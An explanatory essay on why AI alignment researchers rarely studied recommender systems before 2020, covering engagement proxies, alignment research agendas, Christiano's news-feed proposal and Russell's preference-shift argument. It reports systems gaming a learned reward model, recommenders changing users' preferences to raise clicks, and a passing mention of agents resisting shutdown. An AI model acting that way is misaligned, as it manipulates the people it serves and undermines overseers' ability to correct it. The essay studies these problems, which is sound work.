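# Why AI alignment researchers rarely studied recommender systems before 2020

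## Recommender systems and the alignment field before 2020

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks a few items for a user from a very large set. Facebook's News Feed, YouTube's homepage and the rows of films on Netflix all use one. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend or value, and a small research field formed around it in the 2000s and 2010s. By the mid-2010s, recommenders chose much of what billions of people read and watched. Companies trained them largely on clicks, likes and viewing time, which only loosely track what users value. That kind of mismatch was one of the main subjects of alignment research, but alignment researchers wrote little about recommenders before 2020.

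Recommenders go back to the mid-1990s, when GroupLens asked readers of Usenet, an early internet discussion network, to rate posts with a single keystroke. It used other readers' ratings to predict which posts each person would rate highly. *Beyond Engagement* recounts this history as part of its report on a September 2020 workshop held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and news organisations. Amazon and Netflix had recommenders by about 2000. Social media companies adopted them surprisingly late, in the 2010s, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Quartz reported that by January 2018 people watched a billion hours of video a day on YouTube, and that recommendations drove about 70% of that viewing, according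 to the company's chief product officer, Neal Mohan.

### How a large recommender ranked items

A site the size of YouTube cannot run its best model on every video each time a page loads, so engineers split the work into two stages. A fast first stage, called candidate generation, narrows the whole collection to a few hundred videos, and a slower, more accurate model then ranks them. YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) described a design of this kind, with one neural network for each stage, in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*.

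Facebook's first step was easier, because most of what it could show a user came from friends, groups and pages the user already followed. *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm* (Facebook, 2021) reports that each user had more than 1,000 available posts per day on average, which a lightweight model cut to about 500. These details date from 2021, but *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) had already listed the same elements: an inventory of stories, signals about them, predictions of what the user would do, and a relevancy score.

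Most of the machine learning goes into the predictions. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely the user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Narayanan summarizes the method as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. Nearly all the evidence is past behaviour, and nobody programs in a theory of what makes a good recommendation. By his estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped.

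The system then has to turn several predictions into one ranking. Facebook used a weighted sum:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. YouTube's 2019 ranking system worked much the same way, with weights that engineers tuned by hand, according to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019). A final pass applies rules to the whole list, for instance to keep it from being all videos.

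The weights matter a great deal, as a small example shows. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score that it called "meaningful social interactions". From internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked, Narayanan reports that a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Suppose a user has three posts waiting, and only likes (with a weight of 1) and reshares count:

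| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score with reshares at 30 | Score with reshares at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.260 | 0.203 |
| An angry political post | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.350 | 0.065 |
| A local news article | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.140 | 0.083 |

At the 2018 weight the angry post comes first, on the strength of a one-in-a-hundred chance that the user passes it on. At the 2020 weight it comes last. The user's tastes are the same in both columns, and so are the model's predictions. (The probabilities are invented, and generous: on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. The real formula also adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting.)

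Engineers choose between two versions of a system by running an A/B test. They give the new version to a random subset of users, keep a control group on the old one, and compare what the two groups do. At YouTube, Covington and colleagues based the final decision about a new model on live A/B tests, which measured clicks and watch time, among other things. User behaviour is therefore both what the model learns to predict and the standard by which the company decides whether to keep the model.

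That second role can undo attempts to optimize for something else. In early 2021 Facebook used survey answers to train a model that labelled posts "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and demoted the bad ones. The first successful version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook shipped a weaker version, as Narayanan recounts.

### Engagement as a proxy

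Engagement is measured user behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time. Companies have larger goals, including revenue and keeping users for years, but none of those goals helps much in deciding which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement does, because every item shown produces some response, even if the user only scrolls past. Engagement data is also plentiful: YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. Engagement dominates recommendation beyond businesses funded by advertising, including at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC, according to Partnership on AI.

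A proxy of this kind fails when the measured behaviour doesn't match the user's interest. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable to the reader. This was usually true, but not for clickbait, where the headline promises more than the article delivers. A system that maximises clicks will promote clickbait because it counts those clicks the same as clicks on honest headlines.

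YouTube went through several rounds of this. Its recommender at first favoured videos that drew views, which rewarded misleading titles and what YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* jokingly called "cleavage thumbnails". In the later *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), the engineer in charge gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one video after another, only to find people in their bedrooms talking about it. The system counted each of those clicks as a success. In 2012 the company added watch time to the system, and views immediately fell by 20%.

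Watch time had the same weakness. The same engineer admits he stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and says YouTube did not want viewers to regret the time they spent. He describes a gap between behaviour in the moment and reflective preferences, meaning what a person would want after thinking it over. YouTube responded by asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counting only time spent on videos rated four or five, and training a model to predict everyone else's ratings. Fortune (2019) reported that in April 2019 YouTube was still working on a measure called "quality watch time" and had not settled how it would work. Meanwhile, critics inside and outside the company objected to what the old target rewarded.

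A better measure of satisfaction is still a proxy, since, as YouTube's engineer points out, someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Maximising engagement also does not always promote the worst material. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. That figure comes from a company defending its product, but it is a reason not to assume that every harm on a platform results from the training target.

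### The alignment field, 2014 to 2019

Definitions of alignment differ mostly in whose intentions count. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) count the intentions of both a system's designers and its users, and stress that nobody can specify the right action for every case in advance. In 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined alignment in terms of what an AI's operator wants. The choice of definition matters for a news feed because the company operating it and the person scrolling through it may want different things.

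Most of the field usually studied general agents, also called AGI, rather than recommender systems. A general agent is a hypothetical AI that plans and acts competently across most domains. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early write-up by a large grant-maker, found it plausible that people would build systems able to do "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform" within the century. The field feared existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future. Much of its money and many of its people came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

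The alignment field was tiny. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by the researcher Sebastian Farquhar for AI Impacts, reports that nearly all the work in 2014 took place at two institutions, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which spent $1.75 million between them. Spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and Farquhar loosely forecast $10.5 million for 2017. By the end of 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme, many of them small projects with grants from the Future of Life Institute, but few people worked in the field. MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. Wiblin, in a profile for the careers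 charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe.

The alignment field grew faster from 2016. That year, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which tied the subject to ordinary machine learning (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of AI safety*). *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) counted fewer than 20 articles in 2017 and more than 400 a year by 2022 on one preprint server and the Alignment Forum, a website for the field. Some of that rise reflects the forum's opening in 2018.

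These researchers shared a few standard problems. One was the misspecified objective. *Concrete Problems* described a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so might switch off its own vision. Another was how to learn human values from evidence, since people cannot write them down in full. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, treated the objective a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. MIRI researchers also worked on keeping a system correctable, or "corrigible". An agent that maximises a fixed objective will generally score worse on it if people shut the agent down or rewrite the objective, so it has an incentive to stop them.

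Recommenders fit the first two problems closely. A click target is a misspecified objective, and guessing what users value from what they watch means learning values from imperfect evidence. Recommenders fit corrigibility much less closely. When Facebook disliked the effect of its reshare weight, it changed the weight. Finding a better weight was hard, but the software did nothing to prevent the change.

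### The puzzle

By about 2016, a machine-learning recommender system in daily use, with more users than any country had citizens, was optimising a proxy that its own builders distrusted. The alignment field's core worry was powerful optimisation of the wrong objective, but very few papers connected that worry to the recommender system.

The reading list from the Partnership on AI workshop, which the organisers called the first bibliography of research on recommender alignment, suggests how little work there was before 2020. Under the heading "What is recommender alignment?" it has three entries, two from 2020 and Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which is about AI in general. The workshop described the practice as "in its infancy". Participants put the list together, so it may have missed earlier work. Weaker evidence comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who sorted the field's articles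 by the similarity of their text and found five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Categories that broad could easily hide a few papers on news feeds, though probably not a thriving subfield.

What people found in the field also depended on how they measured it. Farquhar counted only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and left out near-term policy and any technical work done for other reasons. His figures would have excluded an engineer at YouTube trying to stop clickbait, however much the work resembled alignment. Recommenders got plenty of attention from the companies that built them and from academics who studied media, but little from people who called their subject alignment.

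"Neglect" here means only that researchers paid the topic little attention, whether or not that was a mistake. Effective altruists use a related word, neglectedness, for how few people and how little money already go to a problem, and they weigh it alongside the problem's scale and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) called the whole field "mostly neglected" by that measure, with funding well under $10 million a year. A field that small leaves almost all possible work undone, and its researchers could have had good reasons for leaving recommender systems to others.

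## What alignment researchers wrote about recommenders up to 2018

Alignment researchers' stated plans are one test of the claim that they neglected recommenders, and four documents cover most of the leading groups. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a plan for aligning "superintelligent" systems, meaning systems that could outthink the best humans at almost anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems that researchers could study with the machine learning of the day. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed the field, including the agendas of MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues described a method they hoped would keep working as agents became more capable than people.

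None of the four papers has a section on recommender systems. Amodei and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues do not mention recommenders or news feeds. In explaining what makes alignment hard, Leike and colleagues come no closer to the topic than a remark about choosing music.

### What the agendas used as examples

MIRI's agenda was the most abstract. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* has about five pages on designing highly reliable agents, under headings such as decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out). It has about two pages on value specification, the topic closest to the problem with using clicks as a target.

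The other authors mostly wrote about robots, games and imaginary agents. Amodei and colleagues illustrated all five of their problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to finish sooner or put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Everitt and colleagues described a boat-racing program that went in circles and crashed into obstacles because its reward function favoured that over winning. As a less extreme example than an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, they gave companies that pollute in pursuit of profit. Leike and colleagues imagined agents that write fantasy novels and research papers. They also gave real examples of measures that produce bad results when a system optimises them directly, but they used scores for machine translation and computer-generated images rather than clicks, which would have made the same point and been familiar to more readers.

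The example in *Concrete Problems* closest to a recommender is an advertising system that uses clicks to judge which ads are most useful and shows popular ads in a larger font. The larger font brings an ad more clicks, which make it look more popular, so a small burst of early interest can keep it on top permanently. A feed that ranks posts by past engagement can fall into the same loop. But Amodei and colleagues thought that engineers could catch such an obvious fault in testing, or replace the system once results were bad, "leading only to a temporary loss of revenue". They considered the company's losses but not the effects on people who saw the ads. They expected more serious problems from agents that act over longer periods.

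The same paper comes close to giving a reason for passing over recommenders. Amodei and colleagues argued that safety matters more as AI systems gain autonomy. They wrote that a system that only gives people recommendations will "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that runs an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. Their example of the safer kind was a speech system, so they may not have been thinking of news feeds, which fit the description badly. People can usually weigh a recommendation before acting on it, but users of a feed have already seen a post before they can weigh it, and they never learn what the ranking left out.

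Leike and colleagues made a similar comparison. They considered a task safer when it offers fewer opportunities for unacceptable outcomes, and said that choosing music for someone offers fewer than cleaning a room. That seems right for one listener's playlist, but it is much less obvious for a system that chooses news for a billion people. Their paper was not meant to cover that case, because they considered one agent serving one user. Anyone designing a shared platform also has to decide whose preferences the system should follow and how to trade off one user's preferences against another's. Leike and colleagues called these questions obviously important but set them aside.

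The absence of recommenders from the literature review by Everitt and colleagues proves little, because they defined their subject by contrast with "today's AI systems that solve only narrow sets of tasks", which excludes YouTube's recommender. They did mention social manipulation, but as something that a future general agent might make worse. They judged that only one agenda, from the Future of Life Institute, was broad enough to cover the legal, economic and political consequences of AI, which would include much of what worried the public about feeds.

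*Concrete Problems* is better evidence of neglect. It aimed to move from speculation about superintelligence to practical problems in modern machine learning, and three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, whose parent company owned YouTube. Yet it used an imaginary robot as its example rather than a recommender system.

The literature review also shows how easily a piece on the subject could go unnoticed. Everitt and colleagues cited blogs, including a post by Paul Christiano dated 30 November 2016 about an idealised reasoner whose beliefs could be influenced by agents inside the simulated worlds it considers. They did not cite *Optimizing the news feed* (Christiano, 2016), which he posted the next day about a system that people were already using.

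### Christiano's proposal

Christiano divided the news feed problem into deciding what the feed should optimise and finding a ranking that does well by that standard. He proposed optimising for users' reflective preferences and using machine learning to find the ranking. A company would survey some of its users about what they would like to see, train a model to predict how users would answer, and rank posts by those predictions.

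Christiano acknowledged in the comments on the post that Facebook was already doing part of this. It asked users how much they liked what they saw, then made ad hoc adjustments, such as pushing down posts that begged for likes. Each adjustment combined a judgement about what users wanted with a guess about how to deliver it. In Christiano's version, the users' considered answers would be the explicit target, and the model would learn the adjustments. Clicks and viewing time could still help predict those answers, but they would no longer be the target themselves.

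This applied ordinary alignment thinking to an unusual subject. Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems*, which had come out six months earlier and included scalable oversight among its five problems. Ideally, a designer would judge the cleaning robot by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training example, so designers rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Concrete Problems* suggested giving the robot the full judgement only occasionally and letting it learn which quick checks predict it.

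On a news feed, clicks are easier to collect than users' judgements in surveys. In 2016, YouTube's engineers settled for an easily collected signal and trained their recommender on completed views.

Two years later Leike and colleagues built their agenda on the same division. One model learns from a user's feedback what to achieve (the "What?"), and an agent then learns how to achieve it (the "How?") by trying to score well according to that model. By then several groups had tried this on Atari games and simulated robots. The method was close to the centre of the alignment field, although applying it to feeds was not.

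The Atari work also exposed a weakness that would matter for a feed. In an experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers trained a model of what the user wanted, froze it, and set a new agent to maximise its predictions. The predicted score rose while the true game score fell sharply, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly. A feed that ranks posts by predicted survey answers could fail in the same way, by promoting posts that the model overrates. Surveying users continuously would help, since new answers can correct the model where it is failing.

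New answers from users help less when users cannot judge the result. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects as one reason people find an outcome hard to evaluate, and give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. The effects of using a news feed for several years could be just as hard to judge, at least for the user. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to human values means picking the right metrics* also warns that optimising for survey answers alone is likely to fail in predictable ways.

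### The exchange with Wei Dai

On the discussion forum where Christiano shared it, the post drew 13 comments. (That same month, a wish list of new features for the forum itself drew 84.)

One commenter, a former Facebook employee, wanted to hear more about how the optimisation changes the user. The commenter thought Facebook gets its clicks by altering people's behaviour, and with it their sense of what is important. This is an early statement of the worry about preference shift, a change in what users want caused by what the system shows them. Another reader suggested showing people what they paid most attention to alongside what they had said they wanted to pay attention to. A third wondered whether more people who cared about such things should go and work at Facebook, but conceded that this might be "hopelessly naive".

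The longest exchange was with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who regularly took part in alignment discussions. Christiano had written that he expected Facebook and similar products to move gradually in this direction over the coming decade, and that it would probably be a bad sign if they did not. Dai asked what would make them do it. He suggested that Facebook might decide to be a better citizen at the expense of profit, governments might force it to change, or users might leave for a paid version or a competitor, but said any of these would surprise him. He also asked why it was not already a bad sign that Facebook had done nothing so far.

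Christiano answered that companies like Facebook and Google care about their public image, and that serving users better would not cost them much advertising revenue. He also thought their owners and engineers sometimes do things simply because they believe the world will be better for it, provided the cost is modest. If Google reorganised its services around what users wanted and Facebook visibly did not, he argued, Facebook's reputation would suffer, especially among the people it hoped to hire. He inferred little from the companies' past inaction, because the culture of technology companies was changing and the public had only recently begun to demand something better.

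He then suggested a bet. He thought it more than 50% likely that, within five years, some Google or Facebook service would survey users in detail about what content to display and explicitly optimise for their answers.

Christiano and Dai disagreed partly about economics. Christiano thought that services like Facebook would eventually maximise total welfare and take their share efficiently, for example through a payment, so the only question was how long this would take. Dai replied that economic theory has many equilibria that do not maximise welfare, such as the one in the standard model of monopoly. Christiano granted that Facebook had probably become worse for users as it turned to making money, though he said he had not looked at his own feed in a few years.

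Dai also pointed out that Facebook seemed to have tried something like this and then backed away. According to an article in Slate, a panel of users had become crucial to how the company judged the quality of the feed, but Facebook had decided that no single source of data was enough and was also testing each change against engagement, time spent on the site and advertising revenue. Dai thought this was the best guide to what Facebook would do next.

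### How the forecast turned out

Christiano's forecast was correct as worded. By its deadline of December 2021, Google was using YouTube viewers' star ratings and a model that predicted them, and the forecast did not require users' answers to be the only target. However, a star rating is arguably not a detailed survey of what someone wants to see, and the account comes from YouTube itself.

Facebook is a less clear case. Partnership on AI treats Facebook's 2017 changes to the news feed as a well-documented example of a large platform taking well-being into account. Facebook's later "bad for the world" model also learned from users' survey answers. *Roiled by election Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth* reports that the posts that reached the most people were more likely to be labeled "bad", which alarmed some employees. But the survey asked about the world, and a user could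 easily think a post was bad for the world and still want to see it.

Dai had listed three ways the proposal went beyond what Facebook was doing in 2016, and these are a stricter test than the bet.

| What the proposal added, in Dai's reading | What Dai expected | What had happened by December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The model optimises only for users' preferences, and not for engagement or revenue | Unlikely, because Facebook would protect its income | No. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model after people began opening the app less often |
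| It uses preferences on reflection instead of current ones | Possibly somewhat more than before | Partly. YouTube's viewers could say that a video had not been worth their time, but a star rating involves little deliberation |
| It predicts each user's own preferences instead of relying on survey averages | Facebook would worry about charges of creating filter bubbles, in which people see only what suits them | Yes, at YouTube |

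Dai lost the argument over wording but was right that Facebook would serve users' preferences only as far as it could without significantly hurting its business. The "bad for the world" episode went almost exactly that way.

Christiano's looser prediction covered the decade to December 2026, and it fared poorly. KGI's *Better Feeds: Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), by an expert group on recommender systems, reported that some platforms still maximised forms of predicted engagement that favoured clicks and likes over stronger signs of long-term value to the user.

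Researchers have meanwhile started building the missing part. *Compass* (2026) presents a tool that prompts people, as they browse, to reflect on what they want in light of what they have been doing, much as the reader in 2016 had suggested. It then adjusts the feed, partly by simulating the user's behaviour so that the platform's algorithm will respond. In tests it led people to browse more purposefully, and their feeds matched their preferences better. However, feeds still depend so much on behaviour that the tool has to imitate it to communicate a preference.

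The proposal also has a problem that neither Christiano nor Dai raised. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed would put first, which supports Christiano's starting point. But they judged a feed as a whole, for instance by its balance of perspectives. A system that predicts a rating for each post could score well on every post and still produce a feed that its user thinks is lopsided.

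### Other work from 2018

Christiano's proposal depends on predicting what people would say after some thought, and in 2018 the non-profit Ought worked on that step with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. A single considered judgement can take hours, so the team wanted to train a model to predict such judgements from a small number of them and many quick ones. They hoped to use the method for personalised recommendations of books and academic papers, among other things. In their tests, however, more than 800 participants answered estimation puzzles and judged whether political statements were true. The team concluded that their data had serious limitations and offered the project partly as a guide to avoiding their mistakes, so it remained unclear whether the method would work for a feed.

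In *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018), Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician in Lausanne, cited the influence of large recommender systems as a reason to treat alignment as already urgent. The roadmap covers alignment in general and breaks it into smaller problems, including collecting reliable data, working out what people would want, and turning that into rewards for a learning system.

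More sustained work began in 2019. That year, Russell used social media as an example in *Human Compatible*, and Vendrov and Nixon proposed work on recommenders to effective altruists in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. Krueger et al. and Jiang et al. also studied how recommenders and their users affect each other.

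## The case, made from 2019, for treating recommenders as an alignment problem

Christiano had treated the news feed as a useful place to apply alignment ideas. By 2019 others were making larger claims. Stuart Russell cited social media as an example of misaligned AI that was already doing serious damage. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued that effective altruists should work on recommenders, mainly because the work would help align general agents later.

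### Russell's example

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, brought up social media in the first chapter, to give readers "an inkling of the fire we're playing with". A company designs an algorithm to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents. The obvious way to do that is to show people things they already like. But people's preferences can change, and some people are easier to predict than others. The better the algorithm can predict what someone will click on, the more reliably it can supply it, and the more money the company makes. So the algorithm does best by changing users until they are more predictable. Russell thought that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that users would therefore drift towards extremes. (He allowed that there might be articles that die-hard centrists reliably click on, but found it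 hard to imagine what they would be.)

For this to happen, the algorithm only needs some way to detect that showing certain posts now leads to more clicks later. It doesn't need any concept of politics, and nobody at the company has to want the result.

An example with invented numbers shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a feed shows a user one post per visit, either mild or extreme. A moderate user clicks on mild posts 10% of the time and on extreme posts 5% of the time. Each extreme post also has a 2% chance of permanently turning the moderate into a partisan, who clicks on extreme posts 20% of the time. A myopic recommender, which maximises only the immediate response, shows the moderate a mild post because it is more likely to be clicked. A long-horizon recommender, which maximises total clicks over many visits, shows the moderate extreme posts if there are enough future visits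 for the partisan's extra clicks to make up for those lost early on.

| Number of visits | Expected clicks if every post is mild | Expected clicks if every post is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 13.5 |

Over 100 visits the recommender gains 3.5 clicks by changing what the user wants, and nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

Russell wrote in an endnote that a simple supervised learning algorithm, which learns to predict clicks from past examples, may not have this effect. He wrote that bandit algorithms (which try out options and favour the ones that work best) and reinforcement learning will have it if they represent the user's state or keep a history of the user's interactions. He added that even a simple algorithm may have the effect if a company uses the algorithm within A/B testing.

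The endnote matters because most recommenders at the time were of the simple kind. Commenting later on the proposal he wrote with his co-author, one of Vendrov and Nixon called recommenders trained by reinforcement learning "a small, but increasing fraction" of the total. YouTube's 2016 system, for example, learned from past viewing, but YouTube also used live A/B tests to decide which models to keep. If one version happens to shift users' tastes in a way that increases viewing before the test ends, the company will choose it without knowing why it won. Russell's argument therefore extends beyond recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, though in the other cases the effect has to appear quickly.

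Russell based his argument on the reach of these algorithms, which directly influence billions of people. He called them not particularly intelligent, and wrote later in the book that they do not even know, in any meaningful sense, that humans exist. *Concrete Problems*, by contrast, had judged in 2016 that a system that only gives people recommendations can typically do limited harm.

Russell also thought a machine could influence people's behavior more easily by changing their expectations and objectives than by changing their circumstances. Offering people money or pointing a gun at them is expensive and difficult for a computer, whereas persuasion is much easier for one that is in contact with them for hours every day and supplies much of their information and entertainment. He expected future machines to have goals such as profit or engagement rather than taking over the world, and he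 included higher scores on user happiness surveys among the goals that only look benign. This poses a difficulty for Christiano's proposal, which made users' survey answers the target, because a capable system could influence people to give higher ratings just as it could influence them to click more reliably.

Russell wrote that the consequences included the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract behind democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He cited no source for these claims in the passage, whose endnote is about algorithms. The claims depend on evidence about how much recommenders change people.

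Russell used the example of news feeds to argue against what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective, and in favour of machines that remain uncertain about what people want. He did not ask alignment researchers to work on the feeds themselves. He turned next to general agents: "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." A reader could accept all of this and still conclude that the urgent task was to prepare for the more intelligent algorithm.

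### How the example spread

Russell was using the example well before the book came out in October 2019. He gave it in a long interview with the MIT researcher Lex Fridman, which his Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in December 2018 in *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018). He also made a point about oversight there that is easier to defend than the claims about fascism. A surgeon with a bad idea finds out after three or four patients, he said, but a drug company may sell billions of pills before anyone notices the heart attacks, so governments require trials first. Software has the same problem of scale, and nobody had asked social media companies to show that their algorithms were safe before applying them to billions of people.

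In early 2019 Russell still seemed to keep the social media example for general audiences. His slides for the Future of Life Institute, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), illustrated misspecified objectives with a robot fetching coffee, a choice between paperclips and staples, and an image classifier that labels a person as a gorilla. Their text does not mention social media, although it lists "plastic" preferences among the complications that real humans present.

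On 25 February he spoke publicly with the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, in a talk recorded in the Long Now Foundation's *Possible Minds* (2019). According to an attendee's notes, *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds* (2019), he said that a "raving fascist or communist is more predictable", and that 50 lines of code had destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy. He also said that advertisers had been changing people's objectives for decades, which makes the mechanism sound less new. The attendee reports arguing with him about the feedback loop.

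The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* opens with a question about the unintended consequences of recommendation algorithms, before any question about value alignment. Russell's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* also gives the example its own slide, headed "Social media catastrophe", which ends by stating that the better the AI, the worse the outcome. A later slide states that with machines that are uncertain about human preferences, the better the AI, the better the outcome. Russell was still using the example in October 2021, when he told the Guardian that a machine would not need to surpass humans in everything to pose a serious risk (Davis, 2021, *'Yeah, we're spooked'*).

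Journalists and other researchers also made this case. Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, followed Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip factory with YouTube, which she called the most alarming example of misaligned AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had already worked on learning objectives at Berkeley, told her that he would probably not have chosen recommendation as "the first test case" for using the technology at a massive scale. Russell suggested in the article that machines could learn people's "meta-preferences", their preferences about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. Someone might be glad if a recommender gave them a taste for opera but object if it gave them a hatred of immigrants, even if both changes produced the same number of clicks.

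When Russell appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020, the host, Rob Wiblin, summarised the argument and added that the algorithms might already have done a lot of damage, though nobody could be sure. He also said that a company might leave a harmful recommender running because it makes money. This partly answers the objection that recommenders would be easy to correct, since the people who could change the software may have reasons not to.

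*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes the Long Now talk and gave the problem its first formal treatment, within a year of the talk. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show cause and effect between a system's decision, the things it affects, and the objective. A system can have what the paper calls a control incentive on a user's opinions when one arrow runs from the posts it chooses to those opinions and another runs from the opinions to the clicks it is rewarded for. Designers can do little about the first arrow, because people's opinions respond to what they read. Designers can remove the second by changing the objective, so that the system is rewarded for the clicks a model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions instead of for actual clicks.

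In the worked example above, an extreme post would then earn 5% on every visit, no matter how many partisans it had created, so the system would always show the mild post. Posts could still change people, but the system would not favour posts for doing so.

The fix is harder to carry out than to draw. If engineers train the prediction model on ordinary data, it will learn from people whose opinions have already shifted, which restores the incentive. The paper suggests training on users who have each seen a single post, or assuming that posts have independent effects. The company would also lose 3.5 clicks per hundred visits in the example, and the paper does not discuss why a company would accept that.

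### Vendrov and Nixon's proposal

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2019, five months before Russell's book. Unlike Russell, Vendrov and Nixon directly called for work on recommenders. They argued that improving these systems was one of the best causes for effective altruists, particularly those who could program or design products.

They used "alignment" mostly as Christiano had, to mean that a system serves users' reflective preferences, but they also wanted the system to take little effort to supervise. Facebook already let people adjust whose posts came first, but almost nobody did because the settings were too much work to create and manage. In one of their examples, users would get a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between politics, sports, entertainment and education, and would mark the division they wanted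 the system to steer towards. In another, someone could type that they wanted to get fitter or see more of their friends, and the system would adjust its recommendations slightly to help.

Vendrov and Nixon's main argument was that work on recommenders might help researchers align general AI systems. Nobody could test an idea on a general agent, because none existed. Researchers who worked on recommenders, they argued, would find out much sooner which ideas failed, and would develop better intuitions and practical experience. They also expected early successes to attract more money and researchers, since companies and users both stood to gain.

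The spillover depends on the two problems overlapping. The most concrete overlap they described was scalable oversight, the problem from *Concrete Problems* of learning from a few careful human judgements and many poor ones. Researchers at the time studied it in gridworlds (tiny simulated mazes) and on simulated robots. Recommenders had millions of users giving feedback of varying quality about goals as complicated as spending more time with friends.

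Robustness was another shared problem. An AI system should not fail catastrophically when given inputs designed to fool it. Intelligence agencies trying to influence elections and companies trying to climb the search rankings constantly attack Facebook, Google and Twitter, with far more resources than any internal team of testers could have. Vendrov and Nixon thought there was no better test of robustness than deploying an aligned recommender at scale.

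Vendrov and Nixon made similar arguments about communication. Language carries more information per second than any other feedback a person can give a machine, and people learn values partly from stories and moral claims, so a system that understood plain-language instructions might learn people's values more accurately. Safe AI systems may also need to explain their choices and ask what users want, which a conversational recommender would have to do every day. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had recently argued that AI safety needed social scientists to study how people judge and reason. Vendrov and Nixon agreed, but thought researchers could learn as much from deployed recommenders, whose operators held the largest records of real human decisions and constantly tried new ways of combining ratings and votes.

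They acknowledged that the work could do harm. If recommenders became helpful and transparent, people might conclude that AI in general was safe and hand it more decisions. The methods that aligned a recommender might then fail on more capable systems, after the public had stopped being sceptical. A company could also use the same methods to increase anger in a feed instead of reducing it, or use its knowledge of users' long-term goals to make a more addictive product. Even a sincere effort could go partly wrong, because a system that suppresses posts that make people angry would suppress anger at a genocide or at the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina, along with any political position that regularly upsets people.

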